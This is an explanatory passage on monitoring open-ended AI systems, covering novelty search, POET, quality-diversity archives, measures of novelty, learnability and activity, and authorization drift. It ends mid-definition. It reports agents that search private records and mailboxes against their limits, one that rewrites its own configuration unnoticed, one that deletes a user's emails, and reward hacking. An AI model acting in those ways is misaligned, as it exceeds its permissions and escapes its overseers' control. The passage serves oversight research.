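# Overseeing open-ended AI systems that have no fixed objective

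## What open-ended systems are and what their overseers lack

An open-ended system is a computer system that keeps producing outputs that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. These outputs, which researchers call artifacts, may be tasks, behaviours, programs or proofs. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea formally. Most machine learning works by directed search, in which an engineer writes down an objective, such as accuracy on a test, and an algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. An open-ended system has no final score of that kind.

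The idea of open-ended systems comes from artificial life, a field that studies evolution in software. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of Tierra, a 1991 simulation in which self-copying programs shared one computer memory and had no goal except to survive and replicate. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. Machine learning researchers took an interest later, partly because nobody can list in advance the problems that lead from today's systems to much more capable ones, and a system that invents its own problems might find them. Language models have made such systems easier to build, since a model trained on human writing can generate sensible variations and estimate which ones people would care about.

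The overseers of an open-ended system are the people who watch it, decide what it may do, and correct or stop it. Many of their usual tools depend on the system having an objective.

### One maze, two kinds of search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) ran a directed and an open-ended search on the same problem. A simulated robot has to drive from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. A small neural network steers it, using six sensors that measure the distance to the walls and four that give the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm breeds the networks by copying the high scorers with random changes, testing the copies and repeating the process.

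In the directed search, a network's score is $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the open-ended search, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the goal plays no part in the score. The score is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $x$ is the place where the robot stopped, the $\mu_i$ are the $k$ nearest stopping places of other robots, and dist is the squared distance between two such places. The comparison covers the current population and an archive, a permanent store of earlier robots that were highly novel in their time. A robot scores well by ending up where no robot has ended up before.

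Directed search reached the goal in 3 of 40 runs on the harder of two maps, novelty search in 39, and random selection of networks in 4. On the easier map, both searches always succeeded, but directed search took 56,334 trials on average and novelty search took 18,274. The harder map has dead ends that run close to the goal, while the true route first leads away from it. Directed search therefore discards robots that start along the true route, because they score worse than robots stuck in dead ends.

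Novelty search has its own limits. In a later set of mazes, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs and the hardest one in only 48, though directed search never solved either. Comparing robots by where they stopped also helped novelty search. Pugh, Soros and Stanley point out in *Quality Diversity* (2016) that a robot that keeps finding new stopping places in a maze will eventually find the exit. Somebody who knew the purpose of a maze chose that measure, so part of the designers' aim entered a search that officially had none.

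### The loop

Novelty search in the maze varies only the solutions. Other systems invent the problems as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built one that designs obstacle courses for a two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. It goes through five steps that most open-ended systems share in some form:

1. Propose a task or variant. POET takes an existing course and alters its gaps, stumps or rough ground.
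2. Filter the proposals. POET keeps a course if some walker seems likely to master it after a reasonable amount of training, and drops courses that look too easy or hopeless.
3. Attempt what remains. A separate neural network trains on each course.
4. Store the result. The course and its walker go into the archive as a pair. Many systems also record the lineage, the chain of ancestors from which an artifact descends.
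5. Choose the next starting point. New courses descend from stored ones. POET also tries walkers from one course on the others, and a newcomer that does better takes the resident's place.

The filter is the part that varies most between systems. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, bred mazes and maze-solvers together and applied only a minimal criterion to each. A solver had to solve at least one maze, and a maze had to be solved by at least one solver, with no reward for doing better. Wang and colleagues object that this rule deletes every maze that no current solver can solve, including those that solvers could learn to solve with a little training.

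In newer systems, the artifact may be part of the AI agent itself. *MetaShare* (2026) describes designs in which one agent works on a task while another rewrites the first agent's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, combines both roles in one program and keeps an archive of its versions.

Many archives keep the best artifact of each kind, not just the best overall, an approach known as quality-diversity search. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, using robot design as an example. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and some features of interest, such as height and weight, then divides the possible feature values into a grid. MAP-Elites starts by placing a batch of random robots in the grid. It then repeatedly picks a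 robot from a random cell, makes an altered copy, measures the copy, and puts it in the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow, heavy robot therefore stays in the archive until a faster robot of the same build replaces it, and its descendants may meanwhile include the fastest light robot. The heavy robot would then be a stepping stone, an artifact that a later, valuable one depended on but did not resemble. Wang and colleagues cite the Innovation Engine, an experiment with evolved pictures, in which pictures of recognisable objects often descended from pictures of unrelated objects. Nobody can tell in advance which artifacts will become stepping stones, so the archive has to keep many that will not.

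POET's results support the idea. Its walkers crossed courses that other walkers could not, whether those others were trained on the courses from scratch or through a curriculum that gradually built up to them. But the test used courses that POET had invented and solved itself, so it is not evidence that POET could master a course that a person chose.

### Three levels of purpose

An open-ended system still serves somebody's purpose. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of purpose. The ideal objective is what the designers hope for, including that the system does no harm. The explicit incentive is the selection pressure they wrote into the code. The agent incentive is what an agent produced by the search ends up pursuing, if that agent can learn.

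Their example is biological evolution, which they treat as if somebody had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence, the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which does not refer to intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, which led to survival and reproduction in the environments where they evolved. These desires no longer reliably lead to either. In rich countries, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and people use birth control.

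In directed search, this kind of gap is a fault, and much of AI safety research tries to close it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that evolution is a more complicated case. Much of what people value on reflection, such as justice or intellectual life, exists because human beings do not spend all their effort on having descendants. An overseer who had steered early humans back to the explicit incentive would have destroyed what the project was for. Still, evolution is a single run with no comparison, and Ecoffet and colleagues call the evidence on whether a second run would go the same way nuanced and inconclusive. The example makes it plausible that a gap can be good, but it gives overseers no way to tell good gaps from bad ones.

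The gap between the first two levels is more basic. Engineers who want an accurate classifier reward accuracy, so the incentive nearly matches the goal. Nobody knows how to reward "produce important discoveries" so directly, because the value of a discovery often becomes clear only later. AI researchers, for example, were unsure of the potential of deep neural networks for many years. So designers reward something else, such as being different or surviving, and bet that good results will follow. Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces lead to those results. The bet was safe in the maze, but the connection between incentive and result is looser in other settings. Pugh, Soros and Stanley note that breeding simulated creatures with different numbers of legs does not by itself make them walk better, and that most published work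 of this kind seeks diversity along such unhelpful dimensions and relies on a separate pressure for quality.

Correcting a wrong guess is also indirect. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and waits to see how people respond. Such indirect control has had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia caused ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were trying to solve.

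### What an objective does for an overseer

The most familiar use of an objective is to measure progress, by plotting the score over time and seeing whether it rises. Lehman and Stanley made such a plot for novelty search too, recording how near the robots came to the goal, although the algorithm never used that measure to choose parents. A goal can thus measure progress without steering the search, provided that somebody can name it. When nobody can, it is easy to mistake activity for progress, because a system can keep producing new output that has little value. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics, or all proteins, may end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules.

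An objective also helps an overseer predict what a system will do, and so notice when something goes wrong. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), which calls for safety work before open-ended agents go into wide use, observes that an ordinary reinforcement-learning system is more likely to do what earns high reward than what earns low reward. An open-ended system gives overseers no such basis for prediction. By definition, an observer who stops learning today will find some of its later artifacts harder to predict than its earlier ones. A monitor that flags surprising output would therefore flag the kind of output the system was designed to produce.

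The same difficulty undermines safety certificates. Sheth and colleagues write the risk of a future artifact $A$, as judged at time $t$, as $R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$, where $h$ is harm and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned so far. An artifact passes if its risk is below a threshold $\epsilon$. But passing is little evidence about the safety of the artifact's descendants, which may resemble nothing the observer has seen. However, the definition of open-endedness guarantees only that later artifacts include less predictable ones, not that they include more harmful ones. Only observation of real systems can show how often the two go together, and so far the evidence is anecdotal. Sheth and colleagues repeat a report that one copy of OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed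 for two weeks.

Overseers also have to decide when to stop a run. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, a run ends when a robot comes to rest within five units of the goal. They had to keep that check for novelty search too, because novelty alone doesn't indicate when the task is done. For MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune suggest stopping when the time or computing budget runs out, or when robots occupy a set share of the grid. But an overseer who stops when the budget runs out can't tell whether something valuable was about to appear. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. FunSearch also had a score for tracking progress, which a system with no fixed objective lacks. Sometimes the decision is clear because a system has started to produce little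 that is new. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, produced less and less that was new after about a month of training, according to Hughes and colleagues.

Blame is the least obvious of the four. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each bit of dirt it collects, so it punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt repeatedly. Whoever wrote the reward made the mistake. If the robot instead smashes a vase because it never met one in training, the mistake lies in the training. Both judgments depend on a statement of what the robot was supposed to do. An open-ended system has no fixed objective, and a harmful artifact may result from hundreds of steps, each of which passed the filter and none of which was meant to produce it.

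Investigators cannot easily rerun the process either. Sheth and colleagues explain that the feedback and internal states along the way are hard to recreate, and that a small early change alters everything after it, which spoils the usual method of changing one thing and comparing the results. A lineage record lists the ancestors but does not show which change mattered. The systems' builders have the same problem. *MetaShare* criticises one design because its agents inherit raw histories, from which a later model has to guess why a predecessor succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search up to a certain point, splitting it into copies with different random seeds and measuring how far the copies diverge. This would at least show how much of an outcome was due to chance.

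### How open-ended systems are in 2026

Few systems in use lack an objective. Sheth and colleagues say fully open-ended AI is not yet widely deployed, and they place existing systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that they could learn from. But the rules of Go define what counts as winning, and AlphaGo cannot discover anything outside Go. POET must stop once its walkers can cross every course its settings can describe.

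Most recent work still relies on some human standard. *DEI* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer memory. The fitness measure that decides a program's place in the archive changes with each iteration, but the researchers judge the results against a fixed set of opponents that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes open-endedness as discovery without a fixed objective, but notes that most self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, still depend on fixed, handcrafted mechanisms to produce improvements. Benchmarks also remain part of the Japanese company Sakana AI's plan for self-improving agents, which would write, benchmark and verify code for their own architectures, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* (2026).

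*RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve themselves, goes further. Its general prompt sets the broad aim of improving the agent's capabilities without losing existing ones, and leaves the agent to choose the direction and establish "legitimate local evidence of progress". A controller must accept each new version before it replaces the old one, but the loading and sampling checks establish only that the new version runs, not that it is better. Someone overseeing a run has a one-sentence aim, a journal of experiments, and evidence that the agent chose and collected itself, whereas AlphaGo's overseers had a win rate.

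## Measuring novelty and learnability

An overseer with no win rate to track can still check whether a system's output keeps changing and whether anyone can learn from it. Hughes and colleagues define both checks by how well an observer predicts the system's output. Other measures count solved tasks or track how long innovations survive. Each measure detects some kinds of worthless activity but misses others.

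### A definition based on prediction

Suppose a system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in order. After seeing the first $t$ of them, an observer forms a statistical model that can predict any later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction, so a high loss means a big surprise. Hughes and colleagues say that the system displays novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

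In words, freeze the observer's model at any moment and pick any future artifact. Some artifact after that one will be even harder for the frozen model to predict. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance variation in what the system produces. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

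A small table of invented losses shows how the conditions work together.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | – | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.2 |

The losses rise along each row, where the observer's knowledge is fixed and the artifacts come from further in the future. This rise is novelty. Learnability is the fall in losses down each column, as the observer sees more history before predicting the same artifact. For example, artifact 4 has a loss of 2.1 for an observer who has seen one artifact and 1.2 for an observer who has seen three.

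The diagonal (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) shows how surprising each artifact was when it arrived, and it barely changes. The system has moved a long way from anything the observer could have predicted at the start, but an overseer who logged only these values might conclude that little was happening. To fill in the other cells, the overseer has to keep copies of the observer's earlier models and test them on later artifacts. This is simple if the observer is a computer model. People can't return to an earlier state of knowledge, so a test with human observers would need separate groups who had seen histories of different lengths.

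Novelty allows the losses to drop for a while, as long as a higher one always comes eventually. Learnability is stricter, because it has to hold for every artifact and every addition to the history. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version for practical use, in which a longer history may fail to improve a prediction, but only with a probability below some small $\delta$. They also restate the definition in terms of compression, replacing the loss with the length of the shortest description that the observer can give of an artifact.

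### Two televisions

Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show that their definition of novelty does not count random output as highly novel. A careless definition would, because random output never repeats itself.

One television shows pure static, which is learnable but not novel. The observer gradually learns the statistics of static, so the values in each column of the table fall. But every future frame is equally hard to predict, so the values in a row might be 1.5, 1.5, 1.5.

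The other television occasionally jumps to a random channel, and each channel has its own random statistics. A jump can surprise the observer, so the values in a row may rise and the television can be novel. It is not learnable, because the old channels contain no information about the next one. The column for artifact 4, for example, might be 2.1, 2.1, 2.1.

Definitions based on complexity should also avoid counting randomness as complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) calls a system open-ended if, for every moment, there is a later one when the system is more complex by a chosen measure. Some of its results hold only for measures that rate random numbers as simple.

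The prediction-based definition deals with static by averaging the loss over chance, which is harder to do in practice. To estimate that average, an overseer would need to run identical copies of the system and compare what they produce. With only one run, the overseer cannot tell an unlucky guess about a random frame from a real surprise. Machine learning researchers have met this problem in agents rewarded for encountering things they cannot predict. These agents can get stuck at a source of random noise. Hughes and colleagues suggest estimating how much of the loss comes from chance and subtracting it.

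They also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset fails to stay novel for the same reason as static noise. An observer able to model the training data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. People may still find the output endlessly novel, because the data cover far more than anyone can remember.

### What the verdict depends on

A finite record cannot show whether a system will keep producing novelty forever, because a system that has produced a thousand increasingly surprising artifacts may then stop, and one that has stalled for just as long may start again. Learnability is easier to refute, because the only counterexample needed is one artifact that a longer history did not, on average, make easier to predict.

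Hughes and colleagues therefore define a finite version, in which a system is open-ended up to a time horizon $\tau$. They put AdA's horizon at about a month. Overseers can test this version, but they have to look for a rising trend in surprise instead of applying the formula literally, because the last artifact before the horizon has no successor that could be more surprising. Passing the test shows that a system is open-ended only for the period tested.

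Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could learn nothing from them. An engineering student would find the designs both new and instructive, while an alien who knew far more about aerospace would understand them all and be surprised by none. The same is true of real Go programs. At some point in a program's training, its style becomes too strange for an average player to learn from, though an expert can still follow it. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never see anything new.

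This dependence on the observer can be useful for oversight. Hughes and colleagues point out that people who no longer understand a system's artifacts can't give informed guidance, and that the system is then no longer open-ended for them. If the losses in the columns stop falling for the people in charge but keep falling for a more capable observer, such as a large language model, the system's artifacts have probably become too hard for those people to understand.

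The choice of loss matters just as much because it determines which features of an artifact count. A research student who reads a rival laboratory's papers will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. An overseer who predicts only a coding agent's test scores will miss a change in how the agent handles its permissions. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could throw away the system's artifacts, invent better ones and give the system credit for them.

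The conditions of novelty and learnability don't take harm into account. Sheth and colleagues describe a system that produces scientific discoveries, some of which would help people make dangerous biological agents. Each discovery could surprise biologists and teach them something, so the system could meet both conditions. Alongside their measure of risk, Sheth and colleagues add a term for fit with human values, which they note can't be derived from novelty and learnability.

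A system can also meet the conditions for novelty and learnability while leaving large gaps in what it explores, because neither condition requires it to search the whole space of possibilities. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Such gaps can remain even after years of human study and millions of machine games.

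### Learning progress

A cheaper measure looks at the agent inside the system instead of an outside observer. Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, compute it from two moving averages and use it, together with a language model's judgement of what is interesting, to choose training tasks. If $s_n$ is the agent's success rate in the $n$-th evaluation, the averages are

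$$p^{\text{recent}}_n = \alpha s_n + (1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{recent}}_{n-1}, \qquad p^{\text{gradual}}_n = \alpha p^{\text{recent}}_n + (1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{gradual}}_{n-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the newest result. The gradual average smooths the recent one a second time, so it reacts more slowly. Learning progress is the gap between them,

$$LP_n = \left|f(p^{\text{recent}}_n) - f(p^{\text{gradual}}_n)\right|,$$

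where $f$ is a reweighting that magnifies differences between low success rates.

This example leaves out $f$, sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and starts both averages at zero. If the agent succeeds 20, 40 and then 60 per cent of the time, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10 and 0.14. If the success rate then stays at 60 per cent, the gap shrinks to 0.11, 0.08 and 0.05, and the curriculum moves on to other tasks. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a falling success rate also produces a gap, so the agent goes back to practise skills it is forgetting.

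Learning progress is robust to noise. If a coin flip decides whether the agent succeeds, both averages settle around one half and the gap between them stays small. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with curricula based on regret, which compare the best known result on a task with the average one and may therefore favour tasks that depend on luck. Learning progress also falls to zero when the agent is not improving. This happens both for tasks it has mastered and for tasks it cannot do at all, so an overseer also needs the success rate to tell them apart.

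As a side effect, the reweighting gives little weight to tasks with high success rates, including those that an untrained agent often completes by accident. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by normalising each success rate against that of an agent acting at random.

Learning progress does not distinguish trivial skills from worthwhile ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement takes some learning, so the agent could make measurable progress forever without learning anything worthwhile. A system that invented its own tasks and was rewarded for learning progress would have an incentive to produce such variations. It could also earn rewards by forgetting a skill and relearning it, because the formula counts change in both directions. Using learning progress only to monitor a system, and not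 to reward it, weakens both incentives.

### Counting challenges that the system creates and solves

Learning progress describes one agent on one task. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which presents a later version of the obstacle-course system POET, measures whether a whole run is still producing new challenges. The measure assumes that if the existing walkers can already solve every new course, the system has not created a new challenge. A course that no walker will ever solve does not count as an achievement either.

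The accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS) goes up by one for each course that meets two conditions. The course must be neither too easy nor too hard, when the system creates it, for the walkers produced so far in the run, including those in the archive. The system must also eventually solve the course. Including archived walkers prevents the system from earning credit for a course that an earlier walker could cross but the current ones no longer can.

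Wang and colleagues plotted the median count from five runs of 60,000 iterations. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The count for Enhanced POET, which can draw far more varied terrain, kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000. They regard this as validation of the measure, since they already expected the original system to run out of new courses. This one comparison shows that the count can detect stagnation when the cause is obvious.

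The slowdown is hard to interpret from the curve alone. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the growing difficulty of the courses, because walkers need more training before the system can create the next ones. A system that was running out of new kinds of courses to generate might show a similar slowdown. The count also lags behind the creation of courses, because a new course is not counted until a walker solves it.

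ANNECS excludes impossible courses and courses that are too easy, but it doesn't measure how different two courses are. Enhanced POET does this separately, by comparing how each course ranks the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. To compare two courses, the system takes these steps:

1. Test every current and archived walker on each course.
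2. Cap very low and very high scores, since complete failure and complete mastery both reveal little.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the distance between the two lists of ranks.

As in novelty search, the score is the average distance to the nearest neighbours, here five. This method uses no information about stumps or gaps, so it could work in other domains. On the original POET's courses, it produced the same diversity and difficulty as a measure designed by hand for those courses, but needed 82 per cent more computation.

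Both measures can overstate novelty. A course where luck heavily affects the rankings could look novel because its rankings would differ from those on other courses. ANNECS can rise because the walkers are brittle. Wang and colleagues found that walkers tend to specialise in particular courses, and a specialist may fail after a small change to the terrain. The system could then add one to the count by altering a course slightly and retraining a walker on it. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising count as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing "novel and interesting environments", but the count shows only that existing agents found the environments difficult and later ones solved them.

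### Comparing a run with a copy that has no selection

Evolutionary activity statistics, an older family of measures from artificial life, go back to work by Bedau and Packard in the early 1990s. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) calls their measures foundational and lists later alternatives, including the MODES toolbox and measures based on compression. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) names activity statistics as one of two main sets of measures for open-ended evolution, and adds that researchers still don't fully agree on how to define it.

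The idea is that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to each component of a system, such as a genotype. The counter $a_i(t)$ goes up by one for every time step in which component $i$ exists. They then calculate three statistics:

- Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present.
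- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by $D(t)$.
- New activity is $\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum a_i(t)$, summed only over components whose counters lie in a narrow band between $a_0$ and $a_1$. The band is high enough to make pure luck an unlikely explanation for a component's survival, but low enough that the component is still fairly new.

Useless components can persist too, so Bedau and colleagues compare the system with a neutral shadow, a second run with the same mutation rate but no natural selection. For each birth in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, and for each death, a randomly chosen individual dies there. Any persistence in the shadow must be due to chance, so they subtract it from the persistence in the real run. They also use the shadow to help set the band for new activity, which surrounds the counter value that is equally common in both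 runs.

Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* shows how much this threshold can matter. Earlier studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecology, used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. The shadow comparison gave a threshold of 50, and between 10 and 50 the real run and the shadow looked nearly the same. Many species that crossed the old threshold may therefore have done so by chance.

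Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, and to fossil records of 7,111 families of organisms and 3,358 families of marine animals. They sorted the results into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
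| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

When Echo runs with almost no mutation, a single genotype fills the world and its counter rises forever. The same happens in the shadow, so the difference is zero, which shows that the rising counter reflects stagnation rather than lasting success. With very high mutation, nearly every child has a new genotype, but the shadow is just as diverse, which shows that the diversity is noise. The random-selection control in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments had a similar purpose.

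The comparison with life on Earth is less secure, partly because the fossil record has no shadow run. Bedau and colleagues assume that a family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted, so the test was easier for the biosphere than for Echo. They also acknowledge that recent rocks contain more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates growth. Standish uses the usual relation between area and number of species to make a rough estimate of the effect of geography. If one continent splits into six equal parts with almost no migration between them, the number of species should rise by a factor of about $6^{0.7} \approx 3.5$, even if evolution is no more inventive than before. Similarly, splitting an AI system's archive into six isolated archives might raise its diversity score without improving anything else.

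Bedau and colleagues call a statistic unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. A quantity that grows logarithmically therefore counts as bounded, even though it never stops growing. Because the definition involves a limit, a finite run can only suggest whether a statistic is unbounded, and the same is true of endless novelty in the definition of Hughes and colleagues.

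Somebody also has to decide in advance what counts as a component. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem, because counters attached to known kinds of component don't directly register a new kind. They expect major innovations to leave traces at other levels. For example, the origin of multicellular life would have shown up in counters attached to cell types. "Use" is also hard to define for AI systems that store everything. An artifact left untouched in an archive still exists, so a counter based on presence would keep rising. A counter that rose only when the system chose the artifact as a starting point would be more informative.

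### A system that passed the test

Channon made the most thorough attempt to find weaknesses in activity statistics, after his own system had passed. His paper *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* applies the statistics to that system, Geb, a simulated world of at most 400 agents that move, mate and kill one another. In one typical run of six million time steps, the agents reproduced more than 580 million times. Diversity stayed bounded because the world was so small, but mean activity kept rising and new activity remained positive. Channon counts this as class 3 because the total activity of all components was still growing. He describes Geb as the first autonomous artificial system to pass.

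Channon's result depended on which component he chose. He first attached counters to whole developmental rules, the genetic instructions that build an agent's neural network. But many mutations changed a rule without affecting the agent, and each started a new counter at zero. He then counted only the parts of a rule where a mutation was likely to affect the agent. The reason for the change is sensible, but an overseer who saw only the final graph would not know that he had tried a different component first.

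Channon's main criticism is that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow's population has little in common with the real one, even though the two runs started out identical. The shadow therefore no longer shows what chance would have done to the real population. He revised the comparison to fix this, and Geb passed the new version as well. He also reports that Stout and Spector deliberately tried to get simple, unlifelike systems into class 3 and failed, because the systems tended either to lose their innovations or to stop producing new ones. This makes the test harder to game than a plain count of new things, at least with simple selection rules.

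Geb's activity statistics put it in the same class as life on Earth, but Channon could explain only its early agents. Members of the first successful species turned in circles while fighting and mating, and rebels evolved to turn and face them. He could say only that the later agents shared features with earlier species but also differed from them. For an observer in his position, Geb may well fail the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues.

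## Telling a productive detour from drift

An open-ended system regularly produces artifacts that serve no current aim, and its overseers have to decide whether to let each one develop, even though a stepping stone and a waste of effort can look the same. In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, a robot that set off along the true route scored worse than one stuck in a dead end. A robot that drove into an empty corner would also have scored worse. Someone with a map could tell the robot on the true route from the one in the corner, but the overseer of a system that invents its own problems has no map, and a stepping stone's value becomes clear only when something valuable descends from it. Drift, a change over time in what the system pursues or tolerates that its overseers did not approve, can also begin with small steps that look harmless.

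### Off-goal and out-of-bounds behaviour

Off-goal behaviour serves no aim that anyone has stated at the time, and can be good or bad. Out-of-bounds behaviour breaks a stated limit, such as a ban on reading private files. An overseer can judge out-of-bounds behaviour immediately, because the limit already exists and the later value of anything the system produces makes no difference.

An agent can be off-goal but within bounds, like a coding agent that writes a tool for drawing diagrams instead of fixing the bug it was given. An agent can also break a limit while serving its goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

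Cao and colleagues define an agent's limits as $B = (D, T, S, H)$: the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and the period in which it may act. For each action $a_i$, the indicator $\varphi(a_i, B)$ equals 1 if the action breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. A run contains a violation if at least one indicator equals 1. They call this "authorization drift", but it doesn't require change over time, since a single forbidden action at the start of a run counts.

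To measure it, they built 648 tasks, each with a laborious permitted route and a forbidden shortcut, and tested 13 language models. A program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92 per cent of its runs but broke a limit in 57 per cent, and the Qwen models broke one in 43 to 61 per cent. On 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary. Llama 4 Maverick broke a limit in only 3 per cent of runs, but it succeeded in only 27 per cent, and an agent that does little has few chances to break a limit.

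These rates do not show how often agents break limits in ordinary use, because a task passed the automatic check only if it tempted the agent in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models in those trials, later had the highest violation rate, which the task selection may have inflated. Some of the limits were also implicit professional norms. People can argue afterwards about whether such a norm applied, so an overseer who wants to judge violations immediately needs to write the limits down before the run.

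A written limit also has to remain in force. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was instructed to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the process that condenses it dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. Because the agent was still pursuing its task, a check for off-goal behaviour might have missed the problem. Checking each action against a copy of the instruction stored outside the agent could have caught the first deletion.

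### When to continue a branch

For behaviour within bounds, the overseer has to weigh chances. Suppose that a branch of the archive has a chance $p$ of leading to something of value $V$, that continuing it costs $c$, and that it has a chance $q$ of causing harm of size $L$. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$pV > c + qL.$$

Take $p = 0.02$, $V = 100$, $c = 1$ and $L = 500$. The expected gain is 2. If $q$ is 0.001, the expected loss is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and the overseer should continue. If $q$ is 0.003, it is $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ and the overseer should stop. The break-even value of $q$ is $(pV - c)/L = 0.002$, so a difference of one or two chances in a thousand can change the decision.

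Novelty measures do not estimate $q$, and two branches with the same score can differ greatly in their chance of harm. A high score might be a reason to raise $p$ if novel artifacts have led to good results in the past. The overseer can influence the size of the harm more easily than its chance. If the branch runs in an isolated environment that reduces $L$ to 50, the overseer can tolerate a chance of harm of up to 0.02.

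A stopped branch can stay in the archive and resume later, but some harm is permanent. The formula leaves out this difference because it treats the decision as final. Suppose the overseer thinks $q$ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003. Continuing has an expected gain of 0.5 in one case and an expected loss of 0.5 in the other, which average to zero. An overseer who learned $q$ first would continue only in the good case and gain 0.25 on average, which is the most that information about $q$ is worth for this branch.

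### Judging an artifact by its descendants

One way to estimate a branch's promise is to develop it a little further and look at its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents that rewrite their own code. Earlier systems of this kind favour parents with high benchmark scores. For example, the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each new agent on a coding benchmark and archives only those that compile and can still edit code. But a mediocre agent's descendants can end up better than those of a high-scoring agent.

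The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity of an agent $a$ is

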